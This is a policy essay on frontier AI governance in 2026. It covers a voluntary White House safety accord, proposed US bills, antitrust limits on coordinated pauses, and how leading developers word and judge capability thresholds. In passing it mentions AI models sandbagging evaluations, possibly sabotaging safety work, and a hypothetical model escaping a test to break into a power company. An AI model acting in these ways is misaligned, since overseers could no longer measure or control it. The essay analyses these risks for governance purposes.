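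Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

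*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. This makes compliance likely, but it also means the accord may change little. It could mainly affect the signatories that had done least, and future executives who might otherwise have dropped an expensive audit.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and these meetings could eventually produce a threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned their own standards body. A model for such a body is Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, require its members to promise to pause. If a member's model failed a test, the member would tell the Forum, which would tell the other members, and all of them would have to stop similar work.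 A standards body that only recommended how to run tests would be useful but would leave each company free to ignore the results.

### Governments as parties

The accord does not bind any Chinese developer. In the same month, during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline does not directly restrain anyone, but it could help in a situation like that of August 1940, when a government could not tell whether the bombing of its capital was a mistake or a change of policy. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company, China could promptly report that the model had escaped from a test, which might persuade the US government not to treat the break-in as an attack. However, a government that really had attacked would give the same explanation, so the US government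 might not believe it without a way to check.

Broader cooperation looks less likely for now. Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would apply even to companies that refuse to sign any agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

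The proposals differ in how much they would require of a developer before the government intervenes. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to Amodei's principles. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If capabilities keep advancing as fast as Amodei fears, the models the drafters had in mind may be out of date by then.

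Approval before release would not have stopped the accident at OpenAI, because the models involved were still in internal testing. A developer can also use a model to speed up its own research for months without releasing it. For dangers that arise before release, evaluators inside the company and limits on the growth of capabilities matter more than release approval. Approval works better against misuse, since a would-be weapon maker usually has to wait until the public can use the model.

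### Which of these is a shared threshold?

The arrangements of 2026 are mostly shared procedures rather than shared thresholds, which would require common wording, a common consequence and an agreed way to judge each model.

| Arrangement | Threshold | Adjudicator | Penalty | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* petition | None that binds a company | None | None | The companies, since only employees signed |
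| Amodei's three steps | Limits on the rate of progress, still to be negotiated | Evaluators would report; companies and governments would have to choose who decides | None yet | Authoritarian states, unless the third step succeeds |
| White House accord | Each company's own | Each company, with advice from its auditor | None | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers, among others |
| US–China hotline | None; it is for reporting incidents | Each government | None | Other countries |
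| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No binding federal safety standards | A federal regulator | The government could block a model | Developers beyond the reach of American law |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | A federal regulator | The government could refuse or block a release | The same |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A federal regulator | Liability, and the government could block a model | The same |

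The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act could lead to real shared thresholds, because a regulator would judge every company's models and could act on the results. The regulator would presumably have to apply some common idea of how much danger is too much, even if it did not write that down as a single number. The private agreements could also lead to shared thresholds, but the companies would have to give up the right, which they have so far kept, to decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous.

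A common procedure can still reduce risk. Suppose each of the three developers in the earlier example has a policy that would hold its yearly risk to 5 percent if its staff followed it, but careless work raises the actual risk to 6 percent. Audits that make all three follow their own policies would cut the total risk from about 16.9 to 14.3 percent. A common threshold that brought each company down to 3 percent would cut it to 8.7 percent, so the audits achieve roughly a third of the reduction that the threshold would. Audits may also be a necessary first step, since companies that cannot show that they follow their own rules will have trouble convincing rivals that they follow a common one.

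Governments and the public may mistake the procedure for the threshold. A company sounds safe when it announces that it has passed an independent audit under a White House agreement, and few readers will ask how much risk the audit allowed.

### Do joint bodies replace law or protect incumbents?

One objection to voluntary bodies is that they give politicians an excuse not to legislate, and the events around the accord lend this some support. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures, and Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Alaga and Schuett make a related argument about private pausing agreements. If dangerous capabilities seriously threaten public safety, they argue, democratic institutions need to be involved, and leaving developers to monitor one another gives the public little assurance.

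Voluntary rules can also provide a basis for law. California and New York wrote their statutes around safety policies that companies had already published, and legislators could do the same with the accord's audits. Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as temporary, until developers accept binding commitments or governments impose them. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, members of the board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions, defend independent bodies on the grounds that AI legislation is necessary but insufficient, because lawmakers respond too slowly to each generation of technology. They have some interest in recommending the kind of body they belong to. Their argument is also stronger for adjusting the details of a test every few months than for deciding whether dangerous models should be legal.

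The companies might use a voluntary body to block a law. A useful sign would be how the accord's signatories respond when Congress considers making its four layers compulsory. A company that already follows them has little reason to object, unless it signed hoping that nobody would check its compliance.

The other main objection is that large companies will write standards that keep smaller ones out. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Complying takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and monitoring cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. Established companies could also write their existing practices into the standard.

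Regulators can avoid much of this by covering only the frontier. California's revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million. The same $20 million would be 4 percent of that, which is substantial but probably bearable. Alaga and Schuett also limit their scheme to frontier models, which they say would exclude the vast majority of models.

A threshold that stops work could favor smaller companies. If Northgate and Calder are six months ahead of a startup and a failed test halts them for four months, the startup can keep working because its model is not yet similar to theirs, and it will be only two months behind when the pause ends. This is good for competition, but the startup will soon reach the same dangerous capability, perhaps with fewer safety staff. The auditor would need to share what it had learned about the danger and bring the startup into the agreement before its model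 caught up. Northgate and Calder have a commercial reason to prefer a common rule that requires audits they can easily afford over one that might make them stop.

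## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to hold back

US antitrust law protects competition among companies, so Northgate and Calder may both break it by agreeing to stop work on a dangerous model, even if they honestly believe they are preventing a disaster. Northgate would face little antitrust risk if it stopped by itself. A strict rule that a company sets for itself therefore has a legal advantage over a shared one, whether or not it is safer.

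### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must first prove an agreement. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the companies need not have signed anything, but showing that they watched one another and behaved alike is not enough.

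Courts judge most agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually lose without a chance to justify the agreement, and the Justice Department can prosecute them criminally.

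A joint pause looks like a limit on output because the companies agree not to supply models that customers want to buy. It also has the economic structure of a cartel, since two companies that fix prices can face the same prisoner's dilemma as two AI developers. Both earn more if prices stay high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law keeps such companies competing because their customers benefit. The public might be safer if AI companies stopped racing, but a judge applying the per se rule would not consider that.

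### Two Supreme Court cases

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan by the association that runs American college sports to limit how many football games each college could televise. The Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot play football unless they agree on some rules. The association still lost because the Court found that the plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without sufficient justification.

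Developers could argue that frontier AI also needs some joint restraint, but this would be difficult because they already sell frontier models without it. They might do better to point out that judges have never seen an agreement like a coordinated pause. Felstead notes that courts are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement.

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to explain why a court should consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price for engineering work. It argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court held that the ban violated section 1 and, in a passage that Felstead quotes, called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that an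 agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

That reasoning is a serious obstacle to a joint pause. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. The difference is mainly one of scale, however, since an unsafe bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer. Developers may have a better argument if customers would buy more AI once they could trust it, because a court could count that as a benefit to competition.

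### Four arrangements and their risks

The legal risk depends on what the companies have promised each other. The grades below largely follow Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | What the companies agree to do | How a court would probably judge it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Nothing | Section 1 does not apply | Low |
| Developers exchange safety findings | Share test methods, results and reports of accidents | Under the rule of reason | Fairly low, unless they also share commercial plans |
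| Each developer signs a contract with a common auditor | Stop when the auditor reports a dangerous result, even at another company | Uncertain, though developers could argue for the rule of reason | Substantial |
| Developers sign a formal pact to pause | Stop together under stated conditions | Possibly as illegal per se | High |

OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay appear to belong in the first row, since each company gave its own reasons. A commitment that depends on what competitors do also belongs there if the company adopted it without consulting them. But a public promise to stop if others do could look like an offer. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled,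 although the competitor had never agreed to anything.

Felstead gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, so keeping the promise might create an agreement.

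Exchanging safety findings is much easier to defend. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Felstead thinks such testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. It becomes riskier if the companies exchange prices or release dates, or test unreleased models from which a rival could infer commercial plans. But a developer deciding whether to hold back would most want to know what its rivals have not yet released and when they plan to release it.

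A common auditor reduces the need for direct contact between competitors. If Osprey fails a test, the auditor tells Calder to stop, so Northgate never speaks to Calder. Felstead points out that the contracts still work like a joint limit on output, since one company's failed test keeps another's product off the market. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, because neither company could choose when the other had to stop.

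A formal pact carries the highest legal risk because the features that might make it work are also evidence against its members. Felstead notes that commitment, duties to notify the others, verification and penalties for cheating all help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Companies that fix prices usually try to leave no records, so prosecutors must piece the agreement together from phone calls and suspicious price changes. Northgate and Calder would write their pact down and pay an auditor to document that both had kept it. A vaguer pact could lower the legal risk, but it would give each company less reason to trust the other.

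What an agreement requires when a model crosses a threshold matters as much as the agreement's form. Requiring every powerful model to have a filter against weapons advice resembles an ordinary product standard, which courts generally judge by its effects, whereas requiring everyone to stop resembles a limit on output. The law is therefore most favorable to shared thresholds that trigger only safeguards, although developers may use part of the safety gain to speed up.

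### Do developers need an exemption?

In the September essay that proposed pacing, Amodei wrote that the US government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or for legislation to begin the work (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, partly supports Altman, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

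Altman's remark is probably right about the measures that OpenAI adopted next, since a company can admit embedded evaluators, publish its test results and improve its safeguards on its own. The remark does not settle whether companies may agree on limits to their models' capabilities, which Altman proposed in November. A private agreement of this kind would be much closer to the last row of the table.

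Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued within a week of the September exchange. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. The complaint also cites the July petition by AI employees, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

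The evidence of an agreement looks thin, because executives can praise the same idea without promising each other to carry it out. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage a cautious legal department, because a company that loses pays three times the damage it caused. If a six-month pause made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million customers, the loss would be $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The customers could collect the full amount from Northgate alone. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government does not object to the pause.

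### Safety as a cover for collusion

A pause could save developers a great deal of money. If Northgate and Calder each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake the other, an agreement to halve that spending saves each $5 billion a year, and neither loses customers to the other. They would have this reason to agree even if their models were harmless. They might also prefer a threshold that their newest competitor is about to cross.

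Several officials and commentators suspect such motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. That report describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

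The two requests Ferguson mentions can be consistent, since a company may want a law and also want permission to act before Congress passes one. But the suspicion has a basis in history. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit for its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the steel makers.

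European law raises similar concerns. The EU's main ban on anticompetitive agreements between companies expressly covers those that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

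In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using technical meetings with Daimler to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. Because the agreement in effect turned the legal minimum into a maximum, explicitly defining a common threshold as a minimum would also make an agreement on it easier to defend in court.

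### Guidance, an exemption or a statute

The least drastic remedy is for the enforcement agencies to explain what they will allow. Their 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. Neither would help with a pause, because a pause works only if few capable competitors remain outside it.

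The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them on February 23, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked about algorithmic pricing and data sharing, among other subjects, but its announcement did not mention AI safety. Felstead reports that several responses did. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidelines should contain.

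The agencies appear to have published no replacement since, as experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for guidance in November. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not name its members. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One worried that relying on existing principles alone might invite agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against safety. The *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids such weighing, and the agencies lack the expertise for it. That member preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

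Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to take a position. A favorable answer would reassure the companies, but it describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop customers or states from suing. General guidelines have the same limits.

Congress could give stronger protection. A 1993 research law already requires courts to judge registered joint research by its effects. It also limits damages to the actual loss, which would be $600 million in the earlier example instead of $1.8 billion. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, end after a fixed time and remain open to review. Those conditions would make a disguised cartel harder to sustain, because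 Northgate and Calder could not keep saving money after they had fixed the problem.

Another legislative model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The draft would protect Northgate if it warned Calder about Osprey, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to stop. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

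The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a possible route for AI safety. Using it could be faster than passing a new statute, but would require approval from a president whose administration has ridiculed the companies' request.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. A company that obeys such a law has not conspired with anyone. A state statute would probably work too, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not apply to restrictions that a state itself imposes. The frontier AI laws in California and New York instead let each developer choose its own thresholds. If a legislature set a threshold, Northgate could still adopt a stricter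 one on its own, but it could not safely ask Calder to agree to it.

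## Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

A legislature or group of developers that writes a common threshold has to describe the dangerous capability in words that different testers will apply the same way. The leading developers worry about similar dangers, but they disagree about whose ability a model must raise, what to compare it with, and how much harm must follow for a capability to count as dangerous.

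### How three companies word their thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 policy with Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Danger | Developer | Whose ability rises | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent |
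| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | A weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Biological or chemical weapons in general | Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Not stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI (Critical) | An expert, or the model itself when connected to laboratory equipment | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
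| New biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI (High) | Attackers | The obstacles that now limit large operations | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI (Critical) | The model itself | Not stated | A catastrophe that one attacker could cause |
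| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | Attackers | Not stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI (High) | OpenAI's researchers | Their own work in 2024 | None directly; it is an early warning |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI (Critical) | The model itself | The pace of progress in 2024 | New risks appear faster than OpenAI can find and reduce them |
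| Automated AI research | Anthropic | The model itself | Anthropic's research staff, or the normal pace of progress | All the other threats develop very quickly |
| Automated AI research | Google DeepMind | The model itself | Google's research teams, or the historical pace of progress | AI development at a potentially destabilizing speed |

Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices can complete the hardest laboratory steps with the tools of 2021, 16 with the AI models already on the market, and 20 with Northgate's Heron. Heron quadruples the 2021 success rate but raises today's by only a quarter, so a developer that compares it with today's market could truthfully call the increase small. If five models in a row each raised the rate by a quarter, it would roughly triple, although no single model had made much difference.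 A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's prevents this, but every later model of similar ability will then count as dangerous, even if withholding it would protect nobody.

OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify how many novices a model must help to meet the threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that range runs from 100 potential weapon makers to a million.

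### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

One of the two ways a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines a competitive cost as within a factor of five.

The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole advancing at twice the normal rate. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

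Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which developers, in a normal year, use 3 times as much computing power and find methods that are 3 times as efficient. This makes the "effective scale" of their models 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which makes effective scale 9 × 9 = 81 times as large, not 18, because the yearly gains multiply.

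This standard is demanding because, if computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3). An AI system that only doubled the pace at which researchers improved their methods would bring the total gain to 27-fold (3 × 9), or 1.5 times the normal rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

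Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The first version set the threshold at compressing two years of progress, as measured between 2018 and 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified capabilities. In July it considered a case in which good ideas are running out and progress would have fallen to half its usual rate, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though it had to satisfy only its own staff.

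### One model, two verdicts

Suppose Northgate's next model, Plover, does so much of the company's research that effective scale grows 200-fold in a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, Plover has raised the rate of progress to about 2.4 times normal. It still needs people to choose its projects and correct its mistakes, so it could not replace the whole staff.

Under Anthropic's wording, Plover crosses the threshold, as long as automation plausibly caused the acceleration and seems likely to increase it. Under OpenAI's wording, Plover would reach only the High level, which requires stronger security but no halt. The Critical level requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A full year at five times the normal rate would multiply effective scale by 9⁵,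 or about 59,000.

Northgate can't tell which rule is stricter from the thresholds alone. OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach, but reaching it triggers a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier, but crossing it requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. If negotiators agree on a numerical threshold before agreeing on what happens when a model crosses it, they could therefore make the common rule weaker than either company's own.

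Actual policies differ in a similar way over Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In tests that OpenAI described in September 2026, Astra took over a well-protected browser and then ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. The same results would not by themselves cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy, which has none for cyberattacks. They would matter there only as part of a broader case, for example if they made it plausible that the model could sabotage its developer's safety work.

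People can disagree about what a threshold requires even when they read the same text. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for cyberattacks. But the accompanying description of the risk mentions models that can also act for long periods without human direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted the ambiguity when the text was new. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of omitting the required safeguards and so violating California's law. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that had both the cyberattack capability and the ability to act alone for long periods.

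### What to measure

The computing power used to train a model is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in the information they can provide about pathogens. Legislators have also chosen different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, because more efficient methods can produce equally capable models with less computing power.

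Test scores measure dangerous capabilities more directly, but a model may have been trained on the answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had entered the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. If several developers shared a test, someone would have to keep the questions secret from all of them and replace the questions regularly.

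In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe a starting point for shared safety standards. One of their proposed measures, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure applies to any language model, and OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. But it tracks general ability more than danger. If Northgate removed all advanced biology from Heron's training data, Heron's perplexity on ordinary text might hardly change, but it could become much less useful to a weapon maker. The proposal also does not specify where the first threshold should be.

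Developers could instead estimate expected harm, as Google DeepMind's wording implies. This is what the public cares about, but testers can't measure it directly. If Heron created a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10 million people, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. An expert who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would estimate 1,000 deaths a year, and no laboratory trial could show which estimate was right.

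Evidence from actual use is harder to dispute. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a company's records should show it, though not necessarily why. But this evidence arrives late. OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm that the speed-up was lasting, it would by then have made 15 months of progress at the normal pace.

Some internal rules set thresholds that no rival could apply. Since August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has required extra monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's engineers presumably understand this threshold, but Calder would need one that did not depend on a competitor's model.

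### Showing danger or failing to rule it out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter controls and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the level. For the 25 days in between, Astra counted as Critical if the standard was that the capability could not be ruled out, but not if the standard was that it had to be confirmed.

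Suppose Northgate and Calder both think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. The model then gets a test result that a dangerous model is three times as likely to get as a harmless one, which raises their estimate to 25 percent. If Northgate acts whenever the chance is above 5 percent, and Calder only when it is above 50 percent, Northgate must act and Calder need not, even though they agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

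OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with frontier AI laws, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had similarly required a positive argument that a model was far enough below its thresholds. Yet Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, despite growing doubts. The company did not rely on that judgment alone and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Still, a rival following OpenAI's practice might have treated the threshold as crossed, given the same uncertainty.

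The cautious standard becomes less useful as models improve. A developer can easily rule out a danger when a model fails simple questions, but capable models pass most quick tests, and passing does not prove that they are dangerous. If every new model is classed as "cannot rule out", the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The standard that requires proof of danger has the opposite problem, since proof may come only after the harm.

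Negotiators could adopt both standards and attach a different consequence to each. Failing to rule out the danger would trigger stronger safeguards, and positive evidence of it would trigger a halt. OpenAI did something like the first part in August. It also reverses the burden of proof in its daily monitoring, where it expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

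### How hard the testers try

A test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do. If Heron completes a difficult step in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but one who lets it try ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who can recognize a correct answer gets the same benefit from repeated attempts.

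This problem affects even careful companies. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the omissions were unlikely to have hidden much. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to use methods that overcome sandbagging or to estimate cautiously how well the model could have done.

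OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may reveal more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts this but objects that the purpose of testing is to find the maximum. It recommends adding a safety buffer to allow for what better testers might achieve, and criticizes the framework for not mentioning one.

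Anthropic's first policy had such a buffer. It required testing often enough to catch a model before its effective scale had grown sixfold, and specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers, because exact methods go out of date and the science was not good enough to set a precise buffer. That is reasonable for one company, but in a common rule it would let Northgate and Calder assume very different attackers. Developers would probably do better to set a minimum for attempts, tools and staff time, and let a technical body raise it.

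### Who makes the final judgment

Precise wording reduces disputes but can't settle all of them, so someone has to decide the rest. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends whether a model needs stronger safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

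Anthropic also requires outside review of some risk reports, but only those that cover a highly capable model and leave out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. If Anthropic concludes that a model does not cross the threshold, outsiders therefore don't have to check that conclusion, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in cases where none is required.

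Anthropic no longer lists exact safeguards for future levels. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, but warns that companies may have very different views of what a good argument is. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. This would matter more than perfecting the threshold's wording, because one competent adjudicator would at least interpret a vague threshold the same way for all five developers.

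### Legal and Chinese definitions

The law has no common definition either. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and serious injuries and the dollar value of damage. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by the abilities of the most advanced models and their possible effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no numerical threshold in the definition. The EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, but California's definition does not mention it.

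Companies keep separate definitions for regulators and for their own policies. OpenAI's document for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its own framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would meet only the first definition. Anthropic also keeps its policy separate from any statutory definition, and uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as threats to human existence.

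The levels in OpenAI's two documents are nevertheless almost the same. The regulatory document's second and third tiers for cyberattacks repeat much of the wording of the High and Critical levels in the other document, and so do its biological tiers. Laws that define the harm differently can therefore lead a company to the same test, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a common threshold. The newer categories are less settled. For example, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no levels for it.

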